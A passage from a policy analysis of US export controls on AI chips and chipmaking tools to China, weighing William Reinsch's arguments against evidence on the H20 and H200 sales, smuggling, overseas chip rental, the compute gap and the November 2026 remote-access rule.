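The main objection to Reinsch's account is that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. Beijing set ambitious targets for chips in its *Made in China 2025* plan, and American restrictions on the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 made self-reliance urgent. Weeks before the October 2022 rule, the leadership privately circulated Document 79, also known as "Delete A" for "Delete America", a plan to remove Western technology from Chinese digital supply chains.

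Reinsch accepts most of this but argues that the controls made the shift to domestic suppliers faster and larger. Before them, Chinese chipmakers often ignored the government's targets and bought the best foreign machines. Afterwards, relying on an American supplier was a business risk, so companies had their own reasons to do what Beijing had been asking. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* supports him, describing earlier demand for China's more advanced chips and tools as "relatively anemic".

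The available numbers don't show how much faster China moved. A 2021 report put the domestic share of tools at 8 percent, and later estimates gave 21 percent for 2022 and 40 percent for 2023. The first figure comes from a different source and may measure something else, so the apparent acceleration may not be real. The later rise followed the ZTE and Huawei restrictions as well as the 2022 rule. Some acceleration is still likely, given what Chinese buyers said about their choices.

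Reinsch's reply also weakens the case for easing the controls. According to the tools paper, China will probably continue on this path even if Washington relaxes them, because Chinese buyers no longer trust American suppliers. In that case, lifting the controls would undo only part of the commercial damage.

### Controls on tools and controls on chips

James A. Lewis, a CSIS colleague who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, argued instead for selling China chips but not the means of making them. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, written after news of Huawei's 5G phone chips, he argued that blocking tool exports together with Japan and the Netherlands had "set China back years", but that restrictions on chips had only accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. He added that chip sales are hard to police because manufacturers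 make chips by the billion, and that buyers can often use older chips in place of newer ones.

In 2021 Reinsch had also preferred to restrict chipmaking technology rather than chips. The tools paper he co-wrote three years later is much more critical of tool controls, but it differs from Lewis less than it appears to. Lewis praised controls that the allies shared, while the paper objects mainly to American rules that are stricter than the allies' rules. It suggests dropping some limits, such as those on memory chips and on 14 and 16 nm logic, to win allied support for the rest.

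McGuire (2025), who favours tighter controls, told Congress that the tool restrictions had slowed China, "but not well enough", and that Japan and the Netherlands should close the gap by matching the American rules. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, the tool controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. SMIC's shortages support both this view of the tool controls and Lewis's.

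Reinsch's claim about chips is harder to test, because Washington restricted chips and tools at the same time. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, in significant part because of export controls. But the tool controls, which limit what Chinese factories can make, may be causing the gap to widen. The chip controls could still have helped Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

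### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

In 2025 Washington began to loosen its chip controls. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the American limits, and earned $12–15 billion from it in China in 2024, according to Brookings. The Commerce Department blocked the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

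Supporters of the sales made what Reinsch calls the "flood the zone" argument. If America exports its chips and their software as widely as possible, they become the global standard, and customers have less reason to buy Chinese. Supporters also argued that the sales pay for the next generation of American products. Opponents replied that the chips would strengthen a military rival.

In August 2025, in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, Reinsch suggested that both sides were wrong about China because Beijing had decided to develop its own chips, and neither denying it American technology nor exporting that technology widely would change its plans. He conceded that exporting widely might still make American technology the standard elsewhere. In his 2026 column, he added that supporters of this approach overlook that, with exports on that scale, some products will inevitably end up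 in China and Russia.

This is consistent with his view that the controls accelerated China's efforts, if "plans" means China's goal and not its pace. The distinction matters for policy because selling chips could be worthwhile if it slowed Chinese development by a few years, even if Beijing never gave up its goal. The Center for a New American Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that such sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence.

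Reinsch objected more strongly to the payment. He knew of no precedent for an export fee. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from the states, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for an export licence. He noted that the constitutional ban may not cover chips shipped to China directly from factories in Taiwan, and that it was unclear who could sue apart from the two companies, which had agreed to pay. He was more concerned that the deal put national security "up for sale". If companies can buy the rule they want, a licence no longer shows that the government has judged an export to be safe.

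Washington had already used chip-design software as a bargaining tool in 2025. It restricted sales of the software to China in late May and lifted the restriction just over a month later, after trade talks in which China agreed to speed up its approvals of rare-earth exports. Reinsch and Junusova expected such episodes to make Beijing more determined to end its dependence on American technology.

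Beijing responded to the H20 as Reinsch had predicted. Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold no H20s after the July reversal.

### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government planned to collect 25 percent of the proceeds by routing the chips through the United States and charging a tariff. An import tariff may avoid the legal problems of an export fee, but Reinsch's objection to selling permission to export applies to both.

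Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the US government had approved about 272,000 chips, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported that November, citing Bloomberg. But Brookings found that by mid-May, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s.

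Brookings offers several explanations for why Beijing turned down the chips. Beijing may accept weaker AI models for now in order to build a chip industry, much as it kept Visa and Mastercard out while its own payment network, UnionPay, caught up. It may also expect Washington to change the rules again, as it did with the H20. And it may care more about spreading adequate AI through the economy than about having the best models. The second explanation complicates Reinsch's claim that selling would never have changed China's plans. Beijing refused the chips after three years of controls and a sudden reversal, and it might have acted differently if American supply had been dependable.

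Brookings concluded prematurely that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of recovering. Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were still negligible in mid-July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August, Beijing let the first chips reach ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

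Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters story, Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is less than the $3 billion or more per quarter that the weaker H20 averaged in 2024, but it is enough to show that Chinese AI companies still wanted American chips. The sales count against Reinsch's suggestion that the day when China neither wanted nor needed American technology "may already have arrived". Huawei could not make enough chips to replace American ones, and Beijing was rationing imports to protect its own chipmakers.

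On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. The United States had issued new export rules the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The halt therefore cannot be counted as another Chinese refusal.

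## Stockpiles, smuggling and the time that controls buy

Few of the H200 chips that Washington licensed reached mainland China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the number at about 40,000 by early November. Chinese companies have obtained far more computing power by buying chips before a rule took effect, buying chips designed to fall just under the limit, acquiring smuggled chips through third countries, and renting chips in data centres abroad. Of these methods, only smuggling clearly broke American rules until November 2026.

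### Buying early and designing to the limit

Any rule that buyers can see coming gives them time to stock up. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the October 2022 rule restricted them. Huawei built up a stock of unfinished chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although US controls forbade it. Those dies are enough for up to 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, which use two each, and they make it hard to tell how many Ascend chips came from SMIC.

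A stockpile of chips becomes less useful each year. According to the same analysis, the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. At that pace, a cluster just big enough to train one year's leading model supplies only about a quarter of what the next year's model needs.

Reinsch uses a 1983 American motorcycle tariff to illustrate the problem with fixed limits. The tariff applied to engines above 700 cc, and Japanese manufacturers soon brought out 695 cc models. Nvidia responded in much the same way to the October 2022 rule, which restricted AI chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. It slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result to China as the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's processing power for AI.

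In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for connections and limited processing power instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but kept fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban of April 2025, with a combined processing power equal to that of only about 220,000 H100s. The motorcycle comparison therefore fits the H800 much better than the H20. A well-placed limit can still considerably reduce the processing power China gets, even when manufacturers design chips right up to it.

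### Smuggling

The most detailed recent estimate of smuggling, from the same Epoch report, is that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents.

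Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch's best guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are of similar size, but they are weak confirmation because ChinaTalk projected the Center's figures forward and Epoch's method for counting sales borrows from the Center's.

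Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The two largest cases show how hard it is to count smuggled chips. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, names the buyer as OBON, a little-known Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

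The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but gave no count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The 50,000 disputed chips account for almost 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged cases. They matter less to the overall estimate because Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

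### Renting chips abroad

Controls on shipments did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the companies never took possession of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly had remote access to about 2,300 advanced chips. Megaspeed offered remote access on a much larger scale, and its customers included Alibaba.

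This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. That test can be hard to apply. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, and that most of Megaspeed's directors were reportedly based in China.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Any measure of how far the controls have set China back therefore reflects the effects of smuggling and renting as well as the controls themselves.

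### Reinsch on leakage and enforcement

In mid-2026, soon after the Trump administration imposed export controls on the most advanced models of the American AI company Anthropic, Reinsch warned that leakage now does more harm. In the same CSIS column he did not side with the China hawks, who he thinks assume that American technology will always be the best and so discount the harm of over-controlling. He gave examples of products where American controls sent buyers to other suppliers, including night-vision equipment and encryption.

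He also criticized the doves, who support "flood the zone", saying they ignore careless sellers and criminals. He doubted that there was a right answer and favored running faster, "which has always been the better answer".

That conclusion does not follow easily from what he wrote about leakage. If each leak does more harm than it used to, stopping leaks matters more too, and spending more on research does not stop them. He does not propose better enforcement in the column.

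Reinsch had been more practical in April 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, a discussion with the host, Jordan Schneider, and the chip analyst Jay Goldberg. He said the greatest mistake in enforcement was to expect it to be 100 percent effective. He gave the example of an Iranian nuclear programme that needed 100,000 centrifuges. Officials who tried to block every centrifuge would fail, but they might hold Iran to 25,000, at five times the price, and stretch the programme from three years to ten.

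He had also lobbied Congress for a bigger BIS budget. Members were sympathetic, he said, but the money never came, and he thought even a 25 percent increase in staff was unlikely. Goldberg suggested giving BIS a thousand inspectors to look into matters such as new data centres in Malaysia. Schneider complained about loopholes in that month's H20 ban, which he said left Huawei a way to get chips from TSMC and did nothing about chipmaking tools.

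Smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates does not prove that the controls have failed if they are judged, as in Reinsch's centrifuge example, by how much longer the buyer takes and how much more it pays. Epoch puts black-market prices at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That is a real cost to China, but it is well short of the fivefold increase in Reinsch's example, and DeepSeek's larger rivals can probably afford it.

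Reinsch also wondered in 2025 whether Nvidia had become too important to punish, like the biggest banks in 2008. The Megaspeed case makes that a reasonable question. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a plan to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a less damaging account in a joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). They said that Justice had taken the lead in a criminal investigation, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

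### How far behind China is

Two common measures of what the controls have achieved are the compute gap, which is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, and the capability lag, which is the number of months Chinese models take to match the best American ones. The controls look effective by the first measure and much less so by the second.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Its assumptions were deliberately generous to Huawei. For example, it assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest figure from people familiar with the company's plans. Epoch AI later arrived at the same figure, so the assumption was less generous than it seemed. But the conclusion that Huawei would remain far behind has held up. Epoch expects Huawei's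 chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

These percentages compare one Chinese company's production with Nvidia's, and they leave out the American chips that China already has. In October 2026, Epoch estimated from customs records and production data that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States and 10 percent to China.

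Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek again named computing power as a constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek has a reason to say this because it wants more chips, but it had little to gain by admitting weakness to customers.

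The case against the controls rests on the models Chinese companies have built. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips, far fewer than American companies were using for comparable models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage of chips probably encouraged many such savings. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. It also finds that the best models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

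Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, concluding that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It also found that the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 was American. The two rankings measure performance differently, and a lead of a few percent can still take months to close.

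A rough calculation shows how much of the gap Chinese developers have made up. If the computing power behind leading models grows by a constant factor each year, then:

delay in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth)

With a sevenfold gap and growth of 4.2 times a year, the delay is about 16 months. Epoch observed an average lag of less than half that. Chinese companies seem to have made up the difference by using chips more efficiently, learning from American models and concentrating chips on their best projects. The calculation is crude because no country puts all its chips into one model. If growth slowed, the same gap would mean a longer delay.

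Chips still matter when developers use them more efficiently. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips can use them too. V3 also ran on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the limit, and other Chinese developers have used smuggled or rented ones. The short lag is therefore partly evidence that the controls had gaps, and weaker evidence of what tighter controls would do.

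### Why the timing of advanced AI matters

Seven months is very little time in most industries, but whether it matters in AI depends on what happens during those months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always mainly about the advanced AI systems that need vast numbers of semiconductors, rather than the semiconductors themselves.

Rhodium's analysis depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies already use AI for parts of this work. Rhodium thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close. If the first country to have such models gains a decisive lead, a delay that covers the critical period could be worth almost any amount of lost sales. Anthropic and many hawks take roughly this view. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects a more gradual effect. If he is right, a lead of a few months matters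 little and the lost sales matter more.

When decisive AI arrives matters as much as how much the controls slow China. If it arrives in 2028, Chinese chipmakers will still be years behind, and the controls will have limited China's computing power when it mattered most. If it arrives in 2038 and China has caught up in chips by then, the controls will no longer be holding it back, but America will have lost sales and helped China build its own chip industry.

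Reinsch's long run is "only a few years" away, so the AI that the hawks expect could arrive at about the same time. This is a problem for his argument, because he has accepted since 2022 that the controls would probably work in the short run. If the decisive period falls within that short run, the harm they do later may not matter much. He does not say in the 2026 column or on ChinaTalk how soon such AI might come. He wrote only that uncontrolled access to the technology is dangerous, whether or not one thinks it threatens humanity's existence. His centrifuge example shows that he values delay for its own sake, but he has not applied that reasoning to AI.

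### November 2026 and the choices ahead

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad. BIS (2026) said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there.

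The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be well over the threshold if they were in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

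A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Hours earlier, Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, after he resigned that month amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

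It is still unclear how many of Nvidia's newest chips are in China. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reported on 16 November that researchers had found traces of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, in Chinese models. Such traces may show which chip a developer used, but the chip could have been in a rented data centre in Malaysia. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that top chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News) found that two of Nvidia's customers in the United States, where a sale is not normally an export, have Chinese owners.

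Rhodium Group calculated what two different policies would do to the compute gap. In one, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through big American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the limits on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The results also depend on how fast China increases its own chip production:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
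|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Enforcement gives America a larger lead than a deal does, whether Chinese production grows slowly or fast. But Reinsch mainly objects that strict controls speed up Chinese production. If enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1, the same as under a deal with slow growth. America would have a wider lead only in the years before 2030, and the value of that lead again depends on when decisive AI arrives.

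Rhodium thinks rivalries within the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will probably produce something between the two policies, while Beijing keeps working towards self-reliance. It argues that under either policy, Washington first has to close off smuggling and unregulated renting.
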